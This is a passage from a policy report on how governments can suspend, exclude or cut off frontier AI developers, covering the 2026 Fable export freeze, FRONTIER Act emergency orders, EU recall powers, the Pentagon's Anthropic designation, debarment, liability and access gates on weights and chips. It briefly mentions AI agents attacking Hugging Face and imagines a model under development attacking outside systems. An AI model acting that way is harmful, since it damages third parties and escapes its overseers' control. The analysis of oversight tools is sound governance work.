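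*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Four weeks earlier, President Trump had expressly disclaimed any compulsory approval of new models in an executive order. A company can't easily refuse a voluntary scheme when the government has just switched off its best products. But the government obtained a fix and a promise of closer cooperation in 18 days, faster than any ordinary regulation could have.

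### Using export law against a safety flaw

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. The bureau can also use an "is-informed" letter to privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one.

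The bureau can issue these letters quickly because few people have to agree to them. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter, as they would a licence application, and that the law did not require them to. He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for all of them.

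The legal basis was plausible but open to question. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from a few countries, including Russia and China, but covered all foreigners. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considered the authority plausible and the facts unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented extension of technology-transfer laws to cover merely using a model.

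The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes the best case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that if officials believed the flaw could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. That is sensible if someone independent judges the merits soon afterward. But in June, Anthropic had no hearing date and no published test for lifting the order, and it had to persuade the department that had imposed it.

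The case has also made the government's testing scheme less voluntary, because developers will consider what happened to Anthropic when deciding whether to offer the government early access. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they do not follow the executive order's pathway.

### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would replace this improvised power with a defined one. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, release or internal use of a model after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power covers internal use because a model can do damage before release, as happened in the Hugging Face attack.

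An IVO's 72-hour referral could start the process, but the Secretary could also act without one. The Secretary could act against any frontier developer, including smaller ones that would not have an IVO. The U.S. House of Representatives text does not require the Secretary to act on a referral, respond to it by a deadline or explain a refusal. State attorneys general could opt in to receive referrals but could not issue emergency orders themselves.

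The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally receive notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary could skip all three if the danger were too imminent, but would have to give written reasons and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem afterwards. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. It would have to describe the source of the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any repair that would remove the risk.

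The developer would then have 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, but the bill does not define that phrase. The Secretary would also appoint any hearing officer, so the department would be reviewing its own order.

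A final order would need a full written finding, and the Secretary could issue it only while the provisional order was still in force. The table shows the latest possible dates for an order served on 1 June.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Developer receives the provisional order | 1 June |
| Developer asks for a hearing | 11 June |
| Secretary decides | 11 July |
| Provisional order expires, unless a final order replaces it | 16 July |
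| Final order expires, unless the Secretary renews it | 14 October |

No court could review the provisional order during those first 45 days, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could set the order aside only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under that test, the judge would consider whether the Secretary had weighed the evidence and reached a rational conclusion, and could uphold the order even if he or she would have decided differently.

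The order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid the suspension by fine-tuning the model and changing its name. It would extend to any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or weights. This matters because developers often use one model to produce training data for the next. The order would not automatically cover a successor the developer had already finished, but the Secretary could name that model in the order.

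Anyone who violated an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day. That is less than 6% of what a company with Anthropic's reported revenue takes in each day, so the fine alone might not stop such a company. The criminal penalty is a stronger deterrent, because a person who wilfully violated an order, or directed others to do so, could go to prison for up to ten years. The US Attorney General could also obtain a court order to enforce compliance without proving irreparable harm.

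### Gaps in section 8

The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a full finding, but only if the department has already published methods for such assessments. A Secretary could therefore avoid the requirement by not publishing any. Congress could prevent this by requiring the department to publish methods before issuing a final order, while still allowing provisional orders in the meantime.

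Section 8 also gives the Secretary no power to restrict how a developer stores a model, although the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes danger from storage. The section covers only development, release and internal use. Suppose an auditor finds that intruders could easily copy the weights of a finished model that nobody is using. The Secretary could ban the developer from using the model until its security improved, but that would not make the stored copy any safer. Adding "storage" to the list would let the Secretary order the developer to move the weights or disconnect the servers that hold them.

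The public might also never hear about a provisional order. The Secretary must send a copy to four congressional committees within three days, but has to publish only final orders, their renewals and decisions to lift an order. Customers would notice if a popular model disappeared, but probably not if the government stopped a training run for six weeks.

### What the bill would have changed in June

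If section 8 had been in force in June, Lutnick would have needed to conclude that Fable posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A demonstration that found minor weaknesses would hardly meet that standard if "imminent" has its everyday meaning. If it literally covers any foreseeable risk that exists today, he might have been able to reach that conclusion. Anthropic would at least have received a description of the danger and written conditions for ending the order.

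The bill might not have ended the freeze any sooner. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on 13 June, the Secretary could have waited until 13 July to decide, but the actual freeze was over by 1 July. No court could have reviewed the evidence in that time either.

Section 8(l) would have mattered more because it makes emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls imposed for that reason would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

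But the ban depends on the reason the government gives. Lutnick's letter of 30 June refers to "diversion risks", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), meaning the risk that the technology reaches the wrong users. A future Secretary could use export law again by citing foreign espionage, or a risk that was serious but not catastrophic. Oddly, the government would then have to follow the strictest procedure for the gravest dangers but could act more freely against smaller ones. A court could examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but that would take time. It would be better to apply the ban to any restriction based mainly on a model's capabilities or safeguards, and to keep ordinary export law for sales to particular foreign buyers.

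### Restriction and recall in the European Union

The EU can already restrict models, and its process relies more on investigation than on emergency action. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if it lacks the information to judge whether the provider complies with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

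Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while a recall also aims to disable the model for those who already have it. An evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, but a restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

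The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The result might resemble Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department, but with a formal decision that a court could review. The provider normally has at least 10 working days to be heard before the Commission acts, unless the matter is urgent.

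Article 93 is less useful against dangers from a model that is still inside the company. Its strongest measures concern making a model available on the European market, and it contains no express power to halt a training run. If a model under development in San Francisco began to attack outside systems, ordering its withdrawal from the European market would have no effect because the developer would not yet be selling it.

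### Permission before release

Two American proposals would have the government examine models before release. Under one, Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, developers would hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The National Security Agency (NSA) would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk. Developers could generally release a model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations, and substantial modifications to a released model would need a new review.

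Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act goes further, though it is still a framework and has not been introduced as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. They would have to renew their charters every 10 years. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities before release. Companies would also have to build in an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order.

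The proposals differ most in what happens when the government does nothing.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can stop a model | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Bill | Secretary of Commerce | The model stays in use |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Law | European Commission | The model stays on sale |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | NSA, through its recommendations | The developer may release the model once the deadline passes |
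| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not yet a bill | Federal approval authority; inspectors in an emergency | The developer may not release a high-risk model |

If the reviewing agency is overworked, Gottheimer's bill could let a dangerous model through unexamined, while Jayapal's framework could keep a safe and useful model off the market for months. The choice depends on how harmful a typical unreviewed release would be, and for most models so far the harm has been small compared with the benefit. That favours Gottheimer's default, provided the government can still issue an emergency order against a model that turns out to be dangerous. De Mooy likewise proposes a fixed review period that ends in release unless the government invokes a defined legal power and gives its reasons.

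A power to shut models down by direct order would be the fastest of these measures, but an intruder who gained control of the shutdown mechanism could disable systems that hospitals and banks rely on. Inspectors could get most of the benefit by telephoning a responsible person at the company, as long as that person faced a serious penalty for not acting.

### How much speed is worth

Supporters of stopping a model quickly argue that software flaws spread within hours and that the government may hold classified evidence it cannot share in advance. A developer that receives notice might also rush to finish a training run or move a model abroad. Opponents reply that officials who act alone and in haste make mistakes, and that customers bear much of the harm. As De Mooy observes, every organisation that relied on Anthropic's models learned in June that the government could cut off an important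 supplier without warning.

An example with invented figures shows that the two sides are closer than they seem. Suppose the Secretary thinks there is a 30% chance that a reported danger is real. If it is, each day of continued use does $500 million of harm. If it isn't, a suspension lasts 19 days and costs the developer and its customers $200 million a day. A hearing would expose half of the mistakes. The table leaves out the cost of justified suspensions, which is similar in all three cases.

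| Procedure | Expected cost of harm before the stop | Expected cost of mistaken suspensions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once, with no hearing | None | $2.66 billion | $2.66 billion |
| Two days' notice and a hearing, then stop | $300 million | $1.33 billion | $1.63 billion |
| Stop at once, with a hearing on the third day | None | $1.54 billion | $1.54 billion |

Either kind of hearing saves more than $1 billion. Giving notice first costs less if the danger would do less than about $350 million of harm a day, and stopping first costs less above that. Section 8 follows this pattern quite well, requiring notice except in urgent cases. Its weakness is that it allows 30 days for the hearing, and a mistaken order would do most of its damage in that time.

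Congress could add a preliminary hearing within three days whenever the Secretary acts without notice. It would only have to catch obvious errors. Difficult technical questions, which officials might say nobody can settle that fast, could wait for the full hearing. In June, for example, Anthropic claimed on the first evening that other models could find the same weaknesses, and a neutral engineer could have tested that claim over the weekend.

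The independence of whoever holds the hearing matters as much as when it is held. De Mooy wants developers to be able to appeal to a different government authority, which would be especially valuable when the administration is already in a dispute with the company. A judge with a security clearance could hear classified evidence in private. Section 8's alternative, a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary, is faster to arrange but would do little to convince anyone that politics played no part.

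### Stopping one company while its rivals carry on

The June order applied only to Anthropic. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same weaknesses as Fable. If those results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to a competitor within minutes, and the freeze achieved little beyond moving Anthropic's customers to its rivals. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar point to the Financial Times. She added that the order cut allied governments off from the models just when they were supposed to use them for cyber defence.

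The government could reasonably reply that Fable's safeguards control access to an unusually capable model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than any other model. A small breach in Fable's safeguards might be an early sign of a larger one, which would expose more than a similar breach at a competitor. Soon afterward, in late June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, a restriction that lasted about two weeks.

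That reply justifies watching Fable more closely than its rivals, but not shutting the model down over a narrow flaw. Anthropic said that no tester had found a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. No company can build perfect safeguards, and William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that no technical fix is permanent. He also warns that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to turn to other countries' technology. A deadline of a week or two to block the technique, with an immediate stop if someone found a broader breach, would have dealt with the danger and done much less harm.

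Reviews before release treat companies more evenly than emergency orders can, because every covered model goes through the same process, while the evidence behind an emergency order usually concerns one model at a time. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to consider whether competing models pose the same risk. A court reviewing a final order could ask about this, since federal agencies normally have to explain why they treat similar cases differently, but by then the company might have been shut down for six weeks.

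If the Secretary could suspend one model without checking others, a company could win customers by reporting a flaw in a competitor's model that its own model shares. The bill should therefore require the Secretary to state in every suspension order whether comparable models have the same flaw and what suspending only one would achieve. If several models share the flaw, the Secretary could give all their developers the same deadline to fix it.

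## Withdrawing contracts, public money and legal protection

A government that cannot order a developer to withdraw a model can still stop buying it. Agencies need much less legal power to act as customers than as regulators. They can also withhold grants, loans or protection from lawsuits, and insurers and private investors can set their own conditions. These threats work only if losing the benefit would cost the developer more than fixing the problem.

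### Suspension and debarment

US federal agencies can bar a company from new contracts by suspending or debarring it. A suspension is temporary and applies during an investigation or court case, while a debarment lasts for a fixed period. Either normally applies across the executive branch and covers new federal grants and loans.

An agency may debar a company after a criminal conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, false statements or similar misconduct. Without a court judgment, the agency must show that the misconduct more likely than not took place. The grounds then include a serious breach of a government contract that was wilful or part of a pattern, and a knowing failure to report credible evidence of certain crimes or false claims. The agency may also debar a company for any other cause serious enough to affect its "present responsibility", meaning whether the government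 can safely deal with it now.

None of these grounds mentions AI safety. An agency could easily apply them to a developer that lied to it about audit results or wilfully left out safeguards its contract required. The case would be much harder if an auditor only found weak safeguards that no contract addressed. The agency would have to use the catch-all, and the developer could reply that it had broken no promise to the government.

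To debar a company, an official sends it a notice with reasons, and the company has 30 days to respond. If it raises a genuine dispute about important facts that no court has settled, the official must hold a fact-finding hearing. The company cannot receive new contracts once the notice is issued, even while it contests the debarment. An official can suspend a company with only adequate evidence and an immediate need to act. A suspension normally ends after 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask for more time, unless legal proceedings have begun. A debarment generally lasts no more than three years.

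Officials may use either measure only to protect the government, not to punish the company. A company that committed fraud two years ago may therefore escape debarment if it has since replaced the managers responsible and fixed its controls, and a debarred company can ask for early release for the same reasons. This approach suits safety audits quite well, because customers care whether the weakness still exists. But it deters less than punishment would, because a developer could neglect its security for two years, repair it within weeks of the official's notice, and keep its contracts.

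### Buying only evaluated models

Debarment deals with companies one at a time. An agency could instead refuse to buy any model that lacks an evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that federal agencies stop running on government devices any frontier system that has not undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". Agencies would also stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work.

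OpenAI wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not to approve or block them. The proposal does not require a model to do well, so one with terrible results would still count as evaluated. For failure to have a consequence, agencies would have to set a minimum result or refuse models with serious unresolved findings.

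It is also unclear what would happen if CAISI fell behind. OpenAI says a developer should be free to release its model if CAISI misses the deadline. But the model would still be unevaluated, so agencies might be unable to buy it even while everybody else was using it. A large developer could probably wait a few months for federal sales, while a small one that depended on them might not survive.

OpenAI and the other large developers that already give CAISI early access to their models would benefit most. If an evaluation took $500,000 of staff time, it would equal 0.1% of federal sales for a company with $500 million in such sales, but 25% for a company with $2 million. Vendors that build products on someone else's model could face the same cost, because OpenAI wants evaluators to examine each system as deployed, including its safeguards. A critic quoted on longform.social says that compliance-heavy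 rules favour the largest developers, who help to write the thresholds and audit templates that others inherit.

There is a good case for the proposal despite OpenAI's interest in it. An agency that handles classified files should know what its AI system can do, and few agencies could find out alone. Congress could reduce the advantage to large companies by paying for small developers' evaluations and letting every vendor rely on a published evaluation of the underlying model. Vendors would then need to test only what they had changed.

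### The Pentagon excludes Anthropic

The best-known exclusion of an AI developer began with a disagreement over contract terms, not an audit. It is relevant here because it has tested how far the government may go in excluding a supplier.

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.

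Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday in late February 2026 to agree. When it did not, he announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes identified in the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

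| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| The government's motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | The failure of contract negotiations |
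| What the Pentagon may do | Stop using Claude and choose another supplier | Remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but may not use powers outside that transaction to punish the supplier for refusing and speaking out. The ruling left the second designation in place, and a Pentagon official soon confirmed that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

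The Washington court then upheld that second designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it doing military work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

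Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the decision. The law firm says the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. The court also excused the lack of a proper procedure beforehand because of urgency, although the government kept using Claude afterwards. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

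The law may still change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

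### What the rulings mean for a failed audit

If the Washington ruling stands, the Pentagon could probably exclude a developer after a bad security audit. The statute covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. A finding that intruders could alter a model's weights fits that description better than a contract dispute does. A finding that the public could use the model to help make a pathogen fits poorly, because it concerns harm to others rather than tampering with the government's systems.

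A safety auditor would normally approve of a developer that builds firm limits into its model and can update the model when it finds a flaw, but the court accepted these abilities as grounds for exclusion. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards that the Pentagon might dislike.

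The officials also argue that the Pentagon announced its decision four days before making the formal determination and supplied its reasons afterwards. An independent audit completed before the decision could prevent that kind of dispute. The government could show a court that it had acted on a specific weakness and treated all suppliers with that weakness alike. An audit that the government ordered after announcing an exclusion would be much less convincing.

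### Misstating security to a government customer

A developer that keeps its federal contracts after failing an audit still has to be honest about its security when it asks for payment. Under the False Claims Act, a company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a developer can't avoid liability by leaving the auditor's report unread. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim at 2025 rates. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

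Two settlements from 2025 show how this works, though neither involved an AI developer. In March MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for compliance with a federal cybersecurity standard. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142, on a scale that goes down to minus 203. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

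In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses while falsely stating that their software met recognised standards. Illumina did not admit liability. The department argued that the company's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines.

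MORSECORP's case is the closer parallel to a failed AI audit. The company left its old score in place for almost a year, when it could have reported the consultant's result at once and begun repairs. The delay gave the government strong evidence that the company knew the score was wrong. An AI developer could create similar evidence against itself by telling an agency its weights were secure after an auditor had found otherwise.

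Suppose agencies pay a developer $40 million over a year for a service that was worth $10 million less because of a weakness the developer concealed. The government could recover $30 million, which is 30 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. The penalties for 12 monthly invoices would add less than $350,000.

The Act has a large gap, however. The false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay, so the government may have no claim if the contract never mentions weight security. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification covers contractors' handling of certain government information, not their protection of models. Agencies could close the gap by requiring developers to confirm every quarter that they have no undisclosed adverse findings about weight security.

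### California drops its liability shield

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. This "certification shield", as the law firm Pillsbury calls it, was a rebuttable presumption in an earlier text of the bill posted on Plural Policy. A court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

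Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives developers no certified status, so there is none to withdraw. Its only benefit to a developer is that, in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, evidence that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law does not require developers to have audits.

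Read literally, that clause covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the result. A developer could point to an audit it had failed, but the injured person's lawyers would then ask to see the report. An adverse finding that the developer had ignored would probably hurt its case more than having no audit. The clause could therefore discourage developers that expect a bad result from volunteering for an audit.

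The law's main sanctions apply to auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity, among other failings. The law doesn't specify what would happen to a developer's earlier audits if its auditor lost the designation.

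Dropping the legal shield meant that developers had less to lose by failing an audit. Suppose a company faces $2 billion of claims and has a 20% chance of losing, for an expected loss of $400 million. A shield that reduced that chance to 10% would be worth $200 million, and a developer would work hard to keep it. But with that much at stake, an auditor earning perhaps $3 million a year would be under enormous pressure, and the shield would leave some people with good claims with nothing. OpenAI itself argues in its June proposal that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors".

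California could have kept the presumption protecting developers but limited it to the risks that the auditor examined. It could also have made the presumption lapse whenever a developer missed the deadline for repairing a serious fault.

### Insurers, lenders and investors

An insurer can require an audit without a new law. Insurers that cover cyberattacks already ask applicants about their security, and a company that answers falsely can lose its policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the manufacturer did not use it on all the systems it had claimed. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation and lost its cover for the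 attack.

Some insurance for AI already depends on an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard. The insurance mainly concerns ordinary business losses, such as those caused when an agent gives a customer false information.

Insurance is much less suited to catastrophic risk. An insurer that covers the first $100 million of damage has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $500 billion, since it would pay $100 million either way. A very rich developer can also do without insurance. If a law required developers to carry substantial cover, an insurer's refusal after a bad audit could keep a model off the market.

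Public funders have more direct control. Federal agencies can withhold payments or end a grant if the recipient breaks its terms, so they could make a yearly security audit one of those terms. The same condition could apply to publicly funded computing time. Lenders could treat a failed audit as a default and demand early repayment, but this might take away the money the developer needs to fix the problems.

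Paying in stages would work better. A public investor that had promised $100 million could pay $60 million at the start, pay $30 million after a satisfactory audit, and reserve $10 million for repairs. If the developer failed the audit, it would have to wait for the $30 million but could use the repair money immediately.

Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, which could include a serious audit finding. Companies warn investors about many risks partly to avoid such claims. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks in the company's prospectus.

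### Why the same cut hurts a small firm more

Losing its Pentagon contract cost Anthropic very little directly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the contract's full value of $200 million in about 26 hours. The company also had $131 billion in hand.

A suspension could bankrupt a small developer. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year, including $6 million from federal agencies, spends $9 million and has $3 million in the bank. After a suspension it would lose $5 million a year and run out of money in just over seven months, well before the suspension's normal 12-month limit. If the auditor had made a mistake, the correction might come too late. An agency should therefore confirm a finding against a small firm before suspending it, unless the danger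 is urgent.

For a large firm, the indirect effects matter more. Anthropic says that its exclusion has damaged its reputation and, by its own estimate, cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that government attitudes could harm its relations with other customers, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

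The broad ban that Hegseth first announced would have been far more serious for Anthropic than losing the Pentagon contract. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. That is roughly $8.3 billion, more than 40 times the value of the contract. If all five had been military contractors and had obeyed the ban, Anthropic would have lost that revenue.

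A broad ban is therefore tempting for a government that wants to influence a rich developer, but it also punishes customers who may have no safety problem. Judge Lin ruled this kind of pressure unlawful when the aim was retaliation. A government that wants a stronger financial penalty for a failed audit would do better to pass a law with larger fines.

### When the government needs the supplier

A government that depends on a few AI companies may be afraid to exclude one, even if it fails an audit. About two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the federal government's central purchasing agency, GSA, announced a 27-month agreement on 10 September 2026 that gives agencies ChatGPT at half price. The former officials point out in their court filing that the Pentagon is still interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, even though it designated the company a risk.

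The Anthropic case shows that the government will sometimes exclude a leading supplier. But that dispute was over control of the product, which the Pentagon cared strongly about, and the government could buy from other developers. Officials may be less willing to give up a useful model because of a safety weakness that mainly threatens people outside the government. Each exclusion would also make the remaining suppliers harder to replace.

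The debarment rules already allow for this difficulty. Agencies can usually continue existing contracts with a debarred company, and an agency head can approve a new one for a compelling reason. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units over their possession of a competitor's documents. The suspension lasted about 20 months, but the Air Force made exceptions for rocket launches it needed. Such exceptions keep essential work going, but a developer that expects one has less reason to fear the penalty.

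Agencies can make the threat of exclusion more credible by preparing to switch before they need to. For example, if a developer's weak security creates an expected loss of $100 million for the government, but replacing its model would cost $300 million, the government would keep the model. If agencies had already tested an alternative and could switch for $60 million, excluding the developer would be worthwhile. Contracts that require developers to help customers move their data and software to a competitor would lower the cost of switching.

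## Cutting access to model weights and computing power

A developer that loses its government contracts can still train and run its models, but it needs the weights to run a model and a great many chips to train a large one. An access gate is a rule that makes access to weights or chips depend on a current, satisfactory audit. As of December 2026, no law in the US, the UK or the EU ties this access to a safety audit. But developers, cloud companies, chip makers and export officials already decide who gets access on other grounds, and any of them could also require a satisfactory audit.

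### How an access gate works

Whoever runs a gate must know who has access and when each holder's audit expires, and be able to cut off a holder whose audit has lapsed. How they do this depends on who the holder is.

| Holder | Lever | Who pulls it | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that owns the weights | Staff credentials; isolated storage | The developer, or a government with the legal power | Copies held elsewhere; what employees know |
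| Cloud company that hosts the weights | The hosting contract; the keys that decrypt the weights | The developer | Any copy the host or an intruder has made |
| Partner firm with early access | Login credentials; the access contract | The developer | What the partner has learned or built with the model |
| Evaluation contractor | Credentials; the test environment | The developer or agency that hired it | Damage to outsiders during a test |
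| Any company that needs chips | Cloud accounts; supply contracts; export licences | Cloud company, chip maker or government | Models already trained |

It is hard to say how long an audit should stay current. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the key assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under that rule, a developer that passed a security audit in March and moved its weights to a new data centre in April would need a new check. But if access ended as soon as the finding lapsed, the developer might keep its weights in the old data centre even if the new one was safer. A grace period of perhaps 30 days for changes reported in advance would avoid this.

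If a cloud host fails its audit, the developer can copy the weights to another host within hours, but it may need months to find enough chips there. It should also change the decryption keys, because it can't be sure the old host deleted every copy. A developer can rely less on a host's honesty by using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the chips work on it. However, commercial versions generally do not protect against physical tampering with the hardware.

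### Copied weights cannot be recalled

None of these measures works on a copy that has already been stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a thief would need only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which it might be possible to work out from the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. At that price, a thief could generate at least 150 billion words for $1 million.

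*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could also pass an unrestricted version on to others. A developer's access therefore has to be cut off before a theft, since doing so afterwards may protect its next model but not the stolen one.

Restricting access to the weights also won't stop the methods used to make them from spreading. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. However, a competitor who learned a method would still have to pay for a training run, unlike one who had the weights.

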